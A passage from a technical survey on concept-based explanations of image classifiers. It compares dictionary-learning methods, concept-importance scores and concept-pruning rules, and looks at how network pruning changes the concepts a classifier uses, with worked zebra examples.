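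The three methods can also disagree about which concept matters most. For "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was the hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. That may be right, but the result also depends on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, which they set to 0.00001 for ImageNet and COCO and 100,000 for CelebA. They have not tested whether people understand FACE's concepts.

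A person still has to name the concepts that all three methods find, and the name may not fit every image. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, choose the names first. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "maple neck" for an electric guitar. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, then rates each phrase at each place in the image, with a small red circle drawn to mark the place. These ratings become the coefficients $H$, and the method fits only the concept vectors $U$. In their guitar photographs, "maple neck" marked the neck each time, while FACE's leading concept moved from one part of the guitar to another. The name may still not fit a new image, because the method then drops CLIP's ratings and fits the coefficients to the activations, as ICE does. A vector fitted to poor CLIP ratings would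 therefore keep its label.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far fit a separate small dictionary for each class, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually learns one large dictionary for all classes. This small neural network first turns the activations at each spatial position into one non-negative coefficient per concept, then multiplies each coefficient by its concept vector and adds up the results. Training adjusts both steps so that the sum comes close to the original activations while most coefficients stay at zero. The TopK version limits the number of nonzero coefficients directly by keeping the $K$ largest and setting the rest to zero.

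Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Archetypal SAE* that sparse autoencoders solve the same problem as k-means, PCA and NMF, with a different restriction on the coefficients. Their practical advantage is that they learn from small batches, like other neural networks, so they can be trained on the whole of ImageNet. The dictionaries in *Archetypal SAE* typically have five times as many concepts as the layer has channels, or 3,840 for DINOv2. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them together. Each patch serves as a grid position, and 1.28 million images yield more than 250 million rows of activations.

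A sparse representation can still use many concepts. In the main comparison, which had 2,000 concepts, 90% of the coefficients were zero, so a typical patch still used around 200.

A second training run gives a different dictionary. Fel and colleagues trained the same autoencoder on the same data four times, changing only the random starting values. They then matched the concepts from two runs so that the pairs were as similar as possible, and used the average cosine similarity to measure stability. For TopK it was 0.54. They interpret this as meaning that roughly half of the concepts survive a rerun, but it could equally mean that most concepts shift part of the way. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in another, where the closest match scored 0.58. The concepts a user reports for a class therefore depend partly on the random starting values.

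Two variants of NMF that accept negative activations were much more stable, at about 0.93, but they reconstructed less of the variation in the activations: 55% and 67%, compared with 90% for TopK.

The archetypal version stabilises the autoencoder by limiting where a concept vector can lie. Each vector must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Geometrically, it has to stay inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data. Averaging over hundreds of millions of rows is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first use k-means to boil them down to 32,000 representative points, the rows of a matrix $C$. The dictionary is then

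$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where each row of $W$ holds the weights for one concept. The term $\Lambda$ lets a vector step slightly outside the hull, which makes up for extreme points that k-means has averaged away. With this relaxation, stability rose to 0.93 and the autoencoder still accounted for 89% of the variation. The concepts it found in DINOv2 include the shadows of dogs, the edges of petals, and barbers but not their customers.

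Stability makes a dictionary easier to trust but doesn't prove that the network works with those concepts. Some of the stability may come from the set-up, because the published code starts each concept at one of the representative points, so runs that share those points also start alike. The dictionary may also contain near-duplicates, so a count of its concepts could include the same one twice. Its coherence, which usually means the similarity between the two most similar vectors, was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK.

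### What happens as k grows

*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery* tests how the chosen number of concepts, $k$, affects the concepts found. The method writes each row of activations as a combination of a few other rows, then groups rows that help to build one another. For the class "police van" in VGG16, the paper computes the links between rows once and then divides the same rows into $k$ groups for each $k$ from two to seven, so that only $k$ changes.

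The finer concepts, and the emergency lights that VGG16 showed only with more than five concepts, therefore came from the same activations as the shorter lists. With five, VGG16 had livery, windows, tyres with the underbody, street and buildings. For the ResNet-50, livery and windows formed one concept, which left one of the five for the lights. The two networks' lists therefore differed partly because the image content was grouped differently into five concepts.

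The method also has an automatic rule for choosing $k$, based on how cleanly the links fall into separate groups. This rule gave two concepts for the police van. Five concepts were one too many for "basketball", because the fifth did not pass its threshold in any test image. The concepts also depend on the layer. In the last block of the ResNet-50, one concept covered the whole upper part of the van, its windows and the buildings behind it, while the previous block had separate concepts for the bodywork, lights and tyres.

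With NMF, a longer list of concepts need not contain the shorter one. PCA adds a sixth vector and leaves the first five unchanged, but NMF adjusts all of its vectors each time $k$ changes, as Zhang and colleagues note. In the worked example, the single concept at $k = 1$ would have been a blend of stripes and grass, and neither concept at $k = 2$ corresponds to that blend. A user who asks for ten concepts and keeps the top five may therefore get a different explanation from one who asks for five.

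Reconstruction error cannot determine how many concepts, $k$, a class needs, because the best achievable error never rises as $k$ grows. With 2,048 concepts for 2,048 channels, each concept vector can be one channel, which gives zero error but an explanation that is just the layer itself.

Scores based on the predictions level off sooner, but the point at which they do so varies between studies. For FACE, the effect of adding and removing concepts grew sharply from 5 to 25 concepts per class and little after that. Akash and colleagues tried 10, 25, 50 and 100 named concepts on 500 ImageNet classes. All four settings kept the network's label every time. The score for removing concepts rose from 0.860 with 10 concepts to 0.902 with 25 and 0.953 with 50, then barely changed with 100. The point where a score levels off shows how many vectors a given method needs before more of them stop helping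 on a given test, so it reflects the method as much as the network.

There is a true number of concepts when researchers build the images themselves. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 kinds, and checked whether each kind got its own concept. The archetypal autoencoders reached about 95% accuracy and TopK about 82%. But the methods did not have to find the right $k$, because every dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were kinds of object.

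No one can say how many concepts, $k$, are correct for photographs of police vans. Livery can be one concept, or several if the network distinguishes stripes from lettering, and both descriptions may fit the same activations correctly. If a concept appears at one value of $k$ and removing it changes the prediction, the network uses it, regardless of the results at other values. But a concept that is missing at one value of $k$ may only have been merged with another, which can be checked by raising $k$.

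## Ranking concepts and pruning those that contribute little

Asking for more concepts makes it less likely that two of them stay merged, but some of the concepts returned barely affect the prediction. Pruning removes these afterwards, using a score for each concept and a rule for which scores are too low. Published methods differ more in their rules than in their scores.

### Scoring a concept

In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues treat scoring concepts as the same problem as making a heatmap. Heatmaps come from attribution methods, which measure how much each pixel affects the class score. The same methods work when the amounts of the concepts take the place of the pixels. Write $\alpha_i$ for the amount of concept $i$ in an image and $u_i$ for its concept vector. The remaining layers of the network, $g$, turn the rebuilt activations into a logit for class $c$:

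$$s(\alpha) = g_c\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i u_i\Big)$$

Every importance score describes how $s$ responds when $\alpha_i$ changes. Gradient times input multiplies the amount of the concept by the slope of the logit:

$$\alpha_i \, \frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

TCAV uses the slope alone, which can be steep even for a concept the image doesn't contain. Multiplying the slope by the amount of the concept in the image gives an absent concept a score of zero.

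Occlusion sets the concept to zero, leaves the others alone and measures how far the logit falls:

$$s(\alpha) - s(\alpha \text{ with } \alpha_i = 0)$$

Sobol indices, which CRAFT uses, come from many random changes. The program multiplies each concept's amount by its own random number between 0 and 1, computes the logit, and repeats this with fresh numbers. The index is the share of the resulting variation that involves concept $i$:

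$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(s(\alpha \odot M) \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(s(\alpha \odot M))}$$

$M$ holds the random numbers, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $M_{\sim i}$ is all the random numbers except the one for concept $i$. The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept $i$ varies.

For the invented zebra photograph with five concepts, the scores for the class "zebra" are as follows:

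| Concept | Slope alone | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Sobol index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripes | 2 | 4 | 4 | 87.6% |
| Legs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5% |
| Mane | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5% |
| Grass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05% |

Gradient times input and occlusion agree exactly. The Sobol indices rank the concepts in the same order but exaggerate the gaps, because in a weighted sum the variance due to a concept grows with the square of its contribution. Stripes, for example, account for 61% of the zebra logit but 88% of its variance. Which concepts a threshold keeps therefore depends on the measure. A 5% threshold would keep grass if applied to shares of the logit, where grass has 7.6%, but drop it if applied to shares of the variance.

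Squaring also removes the sign. If the zebra wore a saddle that lowered the zebra logit by 2, the Sobol index would rank the saddle second, while the other two measures would put it last. The right ranking depends on whether the explanation should include evidence against the class.

### When the scores agree

Gradient times input and occlusion give the same result in the zebra example because the only step after the concepts is a weighted sum. Fel and colleagues prove that integrated gradients and RISE also give the same ranking in this case. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies with added noise, cannot rank concepts at the last layer because the gradient is constant there and every concept scores zero.

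They also prove that the shared ranking is optimal for three tests of importance, including C-Deletion, in which the class score should fall fast as the top-ranked concepts are removed. Whether such tests measure the right thing is disputed. The proof relies on the logit being a sum with one term per concept. Removing one term doesn't change the others, so removing the $n$ concepts with the largest terms lowers the logit the most. An analyst can therefore score the concepts once and keep any number from the top of the list.

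This guarantee covers the logit of one class, but the label depends on how that logit compares with the others. In the zebra photograph, the mane ties for second among the contributions to the zebra logit, but it adds even more to the horse logit, so dropping it widens zebra's lead from 1.75 to 3.25.

At earlier layers, the guarantee fails because concepts can interact. Suppose that a network has separate concepts for stripes on the flank and stripes on the legs, and that its zebra score depends only on whichever is stronger. Both have an amount of 1. Occlusion gives each concept a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other in place. The Sobol index gives each 60%, because random scaling often leaves one weak enough for the other to matter. The two indices add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. The Shapley value, which averages a concept's effect over all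 combinations of the others, would split the credit evenly. A threshold on occlusion would therefore drop both concepts, while a threshold on the Sobol index would keep both.

All of these scores can describe a single image, so pruning the list for a whole class requires combining them across images. Fel and colleagues suggest two summaries. Prevalence is how often a concept is the most important one in an image, and reliability is how often the network classifies those images correctly. For "lemon", one of the less prevalent concepts was a pile of round, yellow objects, and the network was right in only 40% of the images where this concept was the most important. Pruning by prevalence would remove this concept early, even though it could help explain the classifier's mistakes.

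### The four tests in MACE

MACE uses more than importance to prune concepts. For each class, it learns ten weighted mixtures of channels, and each mixture gives a map of where a concept appears. A small network converts each map into 32 numbers that describe the concept regardless of position. A weighted sum of those numbers gives the concept's relevance, which can be negative. The ten relevances together must reproduce the probability the classifier assigns to the class.

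Kumar and colleagues then drop a concept if any of the following is true:

- More than five of the ten images with the highest relevance for the concept belong to other classes.
- The concept has positive relevance in more than 50% of all test images.
- Its map covers 95% of the image on average.
- It has positive relevance in fewer than 5% of the images of its own class.

Only the last of these comes close to testing whether the concept contributes to the class. The others remove concepts that are too general to help a reader much. That is a reasonable aim for an explanation, but the network can still rely on a general concept. In a set of ten animal classes, a concept for "four legs" could easily have positive relevance in more than half of the images. MACE would drop it even if the network used it to rule out other animals. Whether a concept exceeds the 50% limit also depends on which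 classes are in the test set, so MACE might keep the same concept if several legless animals were added.

After pruning, Kumar and colleagues fine-tune MACE but leave the classifier unchanged. MACE then has to account for the class probability using only the remaining concepts, so their relevances can change. This makes the shorter list fit better, but it may also attribute to a remaining concept the classifier's reliance on a dropped one.

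The rules do not test for duplicate concepts. Training pushes the ten concepts of a class apart, but Kumar and colleagues still saw repetitions, which they left out of their illustrations. They also found that hiding the area of a single concept, such as an animal's ears, hardly changed the prediction because the classifier could rely on the others, so they measured the effect of an explanation by hiding the areas of all its concepts together. A rule that dropped every concept that had little effect when removed individually could have dropped them all.

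### A relevance threshold in CoReX

Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, use a single cut-off. Their method, CoReX, treats each channel of the last convolutional layer as a concept and scores it by concept relevance propagation (CRP), a technique that Reduan Achtibat and others developed. CRP starts from the class score and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer:

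$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight in the input to unit $j$ of the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to $j$. If stripes supplied 4 of the 6.6 points in the zebra logit, their relevance is 4, and the rule then divides those 4 points among the units that feed into "stripes". The total relevance stays the same all the way back to the pixels. To get a heatmap for one channel, CRP sets the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero before it continues. The result is closely related to gradient times input, which equals one version of this rule when all biases are zero.

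Most channels have low relevance in any given image. CoReX passes on only the channels whose relevance is above a threshold, which is set at a quantile of the relevance values so that it adapts to each network and set of images. A second program then looks for logical rules that separate two similar classes, such as "it is a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle".

To check the cut-off, Finzel and colleagues switched channels off inside the classifier and measured its F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They first switched off the channels below the threshold, then also those that appeared in the rules. These are the results on training images:

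| Task | Channels | Below threshold | In the rules | F1, all channels | F1, without those below threshold | F1, also without those in the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teapot or vase | 512 | 14 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Natural or scrambled face | 512 | 164 | 44 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | 2,048 | 1,378 | 6 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The threshold worked well for the faces. The classifier performed almost as well without the 164 channels below it, but its performance collapsed without the 44 channels in the rules. For teapots and vases, the threshold removed almost no channels. The number removed varies so much partly because CoReX applies the threshold to each image separately, so a channel seems to need high relevance in only one image to be kept.

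Pruning two-thirds of the tissue classifier's channels reduced its accuracy slightly, and reduced it more on new images, where the F1 score fell from 0.971 to 0.937. Each pruned channel had low relevance, but the contributions of more than a thousand such channels can add up, and the threshold doesn't limit their total.

In two of the three tasks, removing the rule channels as well made almost no difference, because hundreds of other channels could compensate. Yet the rules for teapots matched the classifier's labels in 99.7% of images. A short list of concepts can therefore predict a network's answers even when the network can produce the same answers without them. The 99.7% may overstate how well the rules predict labels for new images, since Finzel and colleagues appear to have measured it on the same images the program learned the rules from.

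The number of concepts in the rules depends heavily on how the program searches. Finzel and colleagues also tried a different rule learner, Popper. Its rules for teapots used three channels when it was set to select concepts before the relations between them, and 370 when it was set to select relations first. The threshold was the same in both cases, and both sets of rules agreed with the classifier on every image.

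### Combining heatmaps instead of discarding them

Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, start from the same relevance technique but merge concepts where CoReX drops them. For one image, CRP can produce about 8,000 heatmaps from a ResNet-34, one for each channel. Their method, DCNE, is meant to find explanations that are few, diverse and useful for telling similar classes apart. It works on one image at a time:

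1. Keep the 300 heatmaps with the highest total relevance.
2. Flatten each into a row of numbers and stack the rows into a matrix.
3. Factorise the matrix with NMF into ten components, and turn each component back into a heatmap.

DCNE makes 10 new heatmaps that together approximate all 300 originals, rather than picking the best 10, which is where the paper's figure of one-thirtieth comes from. The method doesn't directly reward diversity, but when many channels highlight the same wing stripe, one new heatmap can represent all of them, leaving the others free to represent something else.

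To test the result, Kondapaneni and colleagues built a dataset of 300 photographs of two waxwing and three sparrow species that people often confuse. They took two to four distinguishing features per species, such as the cedar waxwing's yellow belly, from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's identification guide, and a hired annotator marked these features in every photograph. No ornithologist judged the explanations themselves. Each feature's score is the overlap (intersection over union) between its marked region and the method's best-fitting heatmap.

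The full set of 300 CRP heatmaps scored highest on average, as expected, since a larger set offers more chances of a good match. DCNE's ten heatmaps came second, ahead of several older heatmap methods, and did better than the full set on the cedar waxwing's belly and the white-crowned sparrow's striped head.

The top ten CRP heatmaps on their own did much worse than DCNE's ten for every species and every feature, although both explanations have the same length and come from the same scores. The channels with the highest relevance tended to highlight the same part of the bird, so the top ten heatmaps were repetitive and missed other parts. Kondapaneni and colleagues also varied how many heatmaps went into the factorisation but kept the number of components at ten. The match improved for every species as the number of heatmaps rose from 10 to 300, so the heatmaps that a strict cut-off would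 have discarded evidently contained useful information.

For most species, the match kept improving up to about 25 components and then got worse, so the test doesn't support ten as the right number. Kondapaneni and colleagues chose ten because it is close to the number of items people can supposedly keep in mind at once.

Merging also has drawbacks. DCNE split the Bohemian waxwing's white wing stripes into two components, although the guide treats them as one feature, and it combined the white-crowned sparrow's orange beak with its striped crown. Either result may reflect how the network works, or only how the factorisation divided the heatmaps. Researchers cannot easily tell which, because a merged heatmap no longer corresponds to a single channel that they could switch off.

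### Removing one concept at a time

Duplicate concepts cause trouble even when the scores are exactly right. Suppose the mane is out of frame in the zebra photograph, so that zebra leads horse by 5.6 to 2.35. Suppose also that the program has split "stripes" into flank stripes and leg stripes, each worth 2 points to zebra and none to horse. Removing either one leaves zebra ahead by 3.6 to 2.35, so testing each concept separately would suggest that both are dispensable. But if both are removed, horse wins by 2.35 to 1.6.

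*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by removing one concept at a time. The system diagnoses medical images from named findings, such as a blue-whitish veil on a mole. One network classifies each finding as present, absent or uncertain, and another computes the diagnosis from those classifications. The system requests findings one by one until its confidence is high enough to stop. Some requested findings add nothing, for example because they are informative only alongside another finding that the first network classified as uncertain.

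ReCAP then prunes the list. It removes a finding $m$ from the current list $L$ only if the most likely diagnosis $y$ stays the same and the probabilities hardly move:

$$\sum_y \big| p(y \mid L \setminus \{m\}) - p(y \mid L) \big| \le \xi$$

The tolerance $\xi$ is 0.05 or 0.10, depending on the dataset. Both conditions are necessary because a tiny shift in the probabilities can reverse the order of two nearly tied diagnoses. After each removal, the program retests the remaining findings using the shortened list. Once one of two duplicates is gone, removing the other would change the probabilities, so the program keeps it. The small shifts can still add up, but after $r$ removals they total at most $r\xi$, and the diagnosis is certain to be unchanged.

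Pruning shortened the lists considerably:

| Images | Findings available | Average list before pruning | Average list after pruning | Lists without errors, before | Lists without errors, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee X-rays | 10 | 5.36 | 2.86 | 88.3% | 90.4% |
| Moles | 8 | 3.82 | 1.68 | 65.0% | 80.8% |
| Breast ultrasound | 7 | 2.77 | 1.76 | 68.0% | 73.3% |
| Blood cells | 29 | 3.81 | 2.15 | 93.1% | 95.8% |

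A list counts as error-free if every finding in it is correct. Shorter lists have fewer chances to be wrong, so some improvement was likely. Diagnostic accuracy stayed the same because the pruning rule doesn't allow the diagnosis to change. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues compare pruning with no pruning, which doesn't show how often a single cut-off would have failed on these images. The findings in the lists come from a fixed medical vocabulary, where exact duplicates should be rarer than among concepts discovered automatically.

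Removing concepts one at a time has a weakness too, because the result can depend on the order. In the zebra example, the procedure would keep either the flank stripes or the leg stripes, depending on which it tried to remove first, and a reader who saw only one might conclude that the network ignored the other. The order can also change the length of the list. Suppose that a label needs more than 2.5 points of support and that three concepts supply 3, 2 and 2 points. Removing the largest first leaves two concepts with 4 points, and neither can then be removed. Removing the two smaller ones first leaves only the largest. Starting with the least important concepts helps in this case, but ReCAP uses a fixed order. The procedure stops when no single concept can be removed, but the remaining list may not be the shortest that would suffice. The search for guaranteed sets has the same problem.

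Pruning with a single cut-off takes much less computation than retesting all the remaining concepts after each removal. A cut-off needs one score per concept, whereas retesting can take up to 55 tests for 10 concepts and about 2.1 million for the 2,048 channels of a ResNet-50's last layer. The extra computation is small for a discovered list of 10 to 25 concepts per class. For thousands of channels, a practical compromise is to discard the weakest with a cut-off, check that the prediction holds with all of them removed, and test only the remaining channels one at a time.

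## What happens to concepts when the network is pruned

The pruning methods in the previous section shorten an explanation without changing the classifier. Network pruning deletes parts of the classifier, usually to save memory or computing time, so an explanation of the original classifier may no longer describe the pruned one accurately.

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, typically the smallest ones, so every channel remains but has fewer inputs. Filter pruning removes whole filters together with their channels. Both tend to lower accuracy at first, so engineers usually retrain the remaining weights, which is called fine-tuning. Many networks can lose most of their weights this way and still classify images about as well as before. Even so, experiments on pruned networks give little support to the idea that a class needs fewer concepts than the full network holds.

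### Channels that still match a concept

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) ran an early test on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They removed the smallest 20% of the weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, retrained the network, and repeated. At each level of pruning, they applied Network Dissection to 2,048 channels late in the network and counted those whose overlap with a labelled concept exceeded 0.05.

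The number of concepts held steady until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then fell gradually. Accuracy began to fall at about the same point. Three networks with different starting weights showed the same pattern. Pruning never increased the number of concepts, so the deleted weights had not been hiding a simpler set.

Many channels lost or changed their concept even though the total stayed steady. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable channels still matched some concept, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. So only a little over half of the original channels kept their concept. Frankle and Bau consider this fairly high, because retraining from an early stage gives a network a lot of room to change. They don't report how many channels switch concepts when the full network is retrained in the same way, so we can't tell how much of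 the change was due to pruning.

A count of channels also doesn't show which concepts a class uses. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) pruned a bird classifier in 15 rounds. After each round, they fitted a weighted sum of labelled concepts that predicted the species from the network's activations. They list the three concepts with the highest weights for each of ten species. Of the 30 entries for the unpruned network, 19 were still in the top three with 90% of the network's weights left, 12 with 73% and 6 with 23%. For the house sparrow, grey breast stayed in the top three throughout, while black upperparts and brown primary colour dropped out and cone-shaped bill and notched tail entered.

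Some of this reshuffling probably means little. Many of the labels overlap (grey breast, grey underparts, grey belly), so a small change in the weights can swap one for another. When only 28% of the weights remained, accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48%, so the last lists come from a classifier that no longer worked well.

Channels can stay readable even in a network that no longer works. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet in three ways and used an automatic score for how well example images predict what else will activate a unit. This score barely correlated with the amount of pruning (0.092), and some networks with 0.1% accuracy still scored high.

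### The parachute class under CRAFT

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) looked at mixtures of channels instead. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and removed up to 70% of its weights in stages. After each stage they reset the surviving weights to their initial values and retrained the network. They then ran CRAFT, which factorises the activations of image crops, with its default of ten concepts, and described the concepts it found for the class "parachute". The numbers in brackets are Sobol importances.

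| Weights removed | Accuracy | Most important concept | Next concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84.15% | Bright canopies against blue sky (0.495) | Blocks of coloured fabric |
| 10% | 83.08% | Small parachutes in a clear sky (0.449) | Red-and-white canopy stripes (0.310) |
| 20% | 84.31% | Close-ups of canopies (0.374) | Blue sky with little else (0.180) |
| 30% | 85.58% | Yellow canopies mixed with red-and-white patterns (0.358) | Water and shoreline (0.200) |
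| 50% | 84.99% | Red canopy sections and multicoloured parachutes (0.320) | Sky with parts of parachutes (0.273) |
| 70% | 83.99% | Suspension lines, stripes and canopies together (0.363) | Mixed patterns, much less important |

Suwal and colleagues conclude that the core concepts survive up to about 20% pruning, and that from 30% onwards the concepts increasingly mix unrelated things, such as fabric folds, vehicles and text. Accuracy does not reflect this mixing, since it was highest at 30% pruning.

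The evidence for those two thresholds is thin, because it rests on the researchers' own inspection of crops from a single class. Someone else could have drawn the line between "mostly sky" and "unrelated" at 20% or 50% pruning. The study uses numerical metrics only for heatmaps. The Gini index measures how concentrated a heatmap is, and ROAD removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far accuracy drops. For one of the two heatmap methods, the ROAD results were best at 50% to 70% pruning, where the concepts looked worst.

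The number of concepts was also fixed at ten, so a mixed concept may only mean that ten were too few for that network. The parachute results show that concepts can change while accuracy doesn't, but they give no pruning level that would carry over to another class, let alone another network.

They also lack an important control, an unpruned network given the same fine-tuning. Siyu Zhang (2026) included one when pruning vision transformers in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. One measure was how well a class's most important units separate that class from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.853 in the original network, 0.791 after removing 70% of the weights and fine-tuning, and 0.773 after fine-tuning alone. Without the unpruned copy, the drop caused by fine-tuning would have looked like an effect of pruning. In the parachute study, every row of the table after the first is a newly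 trained network, so some of the drift might have appeared without any pruning.

### Pruning a chosen concept out of the network

These experiments chose which weights to prune by their size, and the concepts changed as a side effect. Concept-aware Network Pruning (CNP), a 2026 method, instead starts from a concept that someone wants to remove. Danek and Ramaswamy apply it to watermarks in *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a watermark, so a network can learn to recognise cartons partly by the watermark.

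CNP finds the concept with a technique from Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. It splits the 512 channels of a middle layer of VGG-16 into four subspaces of 128 dimensions each, all perpendicular to one another. If $a$ holds the activations at one place and $U_k$ holds the directions of subspace $k$, then

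$$a = \sum_{k=1}^{4} U_k U_k^{\top} a$$

so inserting this step into the network changes nothing. The relevance of a subspace is

$$R_k = (U_k^{\top} a)^{\top} (U_k^{\top} c)$$

where $c$ is each channel's relevance divided by its activation. The four relevances add up to the total for the layer. The program rotates the subspaces until each is highly relevant in at least some images and none takes nearly all the relevance.

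Silencing a concept can change several channels without deleting any of them. Consider an invented case with two channels and two concepts, each a one-dimensional subspace. The concepts have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and both channels have an activation of 5, so the amounts of the two concepts are 7 and 1. Removing the second concept changes the activations to (5.6, 4.2), whereas deleting a channel would set its activation to zero and leave the other at 5.

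Chormai and colleagues stop short of pruning. They subtract the watermark subspace's unusually high relevance from the "carton" score and leave every weight alone. In a test with cartons and four similar classes, adding watermarks to a quarter of the other images had cut accuracy from about 82% to 76%, and the subtraction won back 3.6 points. This is a halfway case, because it changes the predictions but not the network. CNP makes the removal permanent:

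1. Insert the four subspaces after the chosen layer and identify the unwanted one, either from its heatmaps or by testing how well it predicts labelled watermarks.
2. Set that subspace's directions to zero, so that later layers no longer receive its signal.
3. Compute every filter's relevance to the class. Filters that mainly served the silenced concept should now have little.
4. Remove the 5% of filters with the least relevance.
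5. Bypass the inserted step, fine-tune for two passes through the training images, then switch the step back on.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until up to 80% of the filters are gone, then delete the inserted step and fine-tune once more.

Danek and Ramaswamy first tested CNP on a network that had to tell cartons from dugongs, which are large sea mammals. They identified the watermark subspace easily, with an average precision of 0.97 according to their poster. They compared CNP with pruning by relevance alone, over five runs. CNP had higher overall accuracy throughout, and it did better on dugong photographs with watermarks, which are the images most likely to fool a network that relies on the mark.

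The second task was to tell crates from packets, which look much more alike. Before pruning, the network classified only about 60% of the watermarked packets correctly, and CNP did not significantly improve this. Danek and Ramaswamy suggest that when a network depends heavily on a concept, fine-tuning may re-encode it in the other subspaces.

This could happen in any round of fine-tuning, because Step 5 restores the watermark signal each time, and the signal helps classify the training images if watermarks still appear with crates in them. But this explanation remains a conjecture. Danek and Ramaswamy did not test it because they would have had to find the subspaces again after each round, which they considered too demanding. The original split may also have left some of the watermark in the other three subspaces.

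Language models can re-encode concepts after pruning. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes pruning the neurons that DistilBERT, a small language model, used most for recognising names in text. Performance dropped drastically, but the F1 score was within about 0.02 of the original after two passes of retraining and had fully recovered after eight, because the concepts had moved to remaining neurons in earlier layers.

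### Backup pathways

A network may not need retraining after losing part of a concept if it already holds duplicates of that part. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) looked for such duplicates in two small networks, a three-layer one that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even and a five-layer one that sorts animals into carnivores and herbivores. They scored every filter on each of 21 concepts for digits or 49 for animals. A connection between filters in successive layers counts as a conceptual pathway if their concept scores rise and fall together across images, as when the score for "cornered shape" in one filter varies with the score for "digit 7" in a filter of the next layer.

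Mu and colleagues cut these connections, starting with the most strongly correlated. For digits, cutting a small share hardly affected accuracy, which they attribute to backup pathways with similar content. As the share approached 30%, accuracy fell sharply to about 50%, no better than guessing. Cutting other connections had far less effect, and the network was still right about 60% of the time with nearly 95% of them gone.

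This pattern fits duplication, but Mu and colleagues did not test for it directly by cutting one pathway with and without its supposed backup. The animal results also do not support their interpretation. They take the fall in accuracy to as low as 40%, below chance, as a sign that the cuts destroyed essential meaning. However, the two classes were split about 60 to 40, so a broken network that always gave the same answer would score about 40% or 60%.

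Duplication makes it harder to say that a class needs a concept. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports switching off the 20 filters most relevant to a watermark, one after another. The filters had been helping the prediction, but the label stayed the same without them. The network did use the watermark, so an explanation that left it out because the label hadn't changed would have hidden a real weakness.

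Units missing from a list of important units can still be useful. Formica, Bombarda and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components*, learned rules for recognising ten classes from the neurons of a VGG-19, then deleted every neuron in two late layers that did not appear in any rule. The first round removed 3,213 of 8,192 neurons and lowered accuracy by three points. After 70 rounds, the network had 72% fewer parameters, and accuracy had dropped from 84.79% to 75.24%. The rules came from decision trees, and a tree that already uses one neuron gains nothing from its duplicate, so at least some of the deleted neurons were probably backups for neurons in the rules.

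Showing that a network can do without a concept requires removing the concept's duplicates too, as with the flank and leg stripes in the zebra example. If the network is retrained, the result also depends on what other clues the images offer. A network hardly needs a watermark to tell dugongs from cartons, because they differ in so many other ways, but it has fewer other differences to use when separating crates from packets.

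Pruning also makes a network less redundant. Zhang fixed a random 10% of the nodes in a vision transformer and its pruned versions at their average activations. The unpruned network kept 76% of its accuracy, networks with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept 1% or 2%. A concept that is dispensable in the full network may therefore be necessary in its pruned version, even if both give the same labels. Pruning did not shrink the smallest set of nodes that Zhang's search found for reproducing the network's yes-or-no decision about a class. That set averaged 15.0% of all nodes before pruning and 15.6% to 15.9% afterwards.

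## The case for a handful of concepts

A network can spread what it has learned about a class over hundreds of channels, many of them near-duplicates, but nobody can use an explanation with hundreds of entries. People read explanations to predict what the classifier will do next, catch mistakes or decide whether to rely on it, and they can keep only a few things in mind at once. A few concepts also usually supply most of the support for a class, as stripes did for the zebra, so an explanation should lose little by leaving out the rest. On this view, an explanation should list perhaps five to ten concepts, and a hundredth concept makes it worse even if the network uses that concept.

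### How many items people can hold in mind

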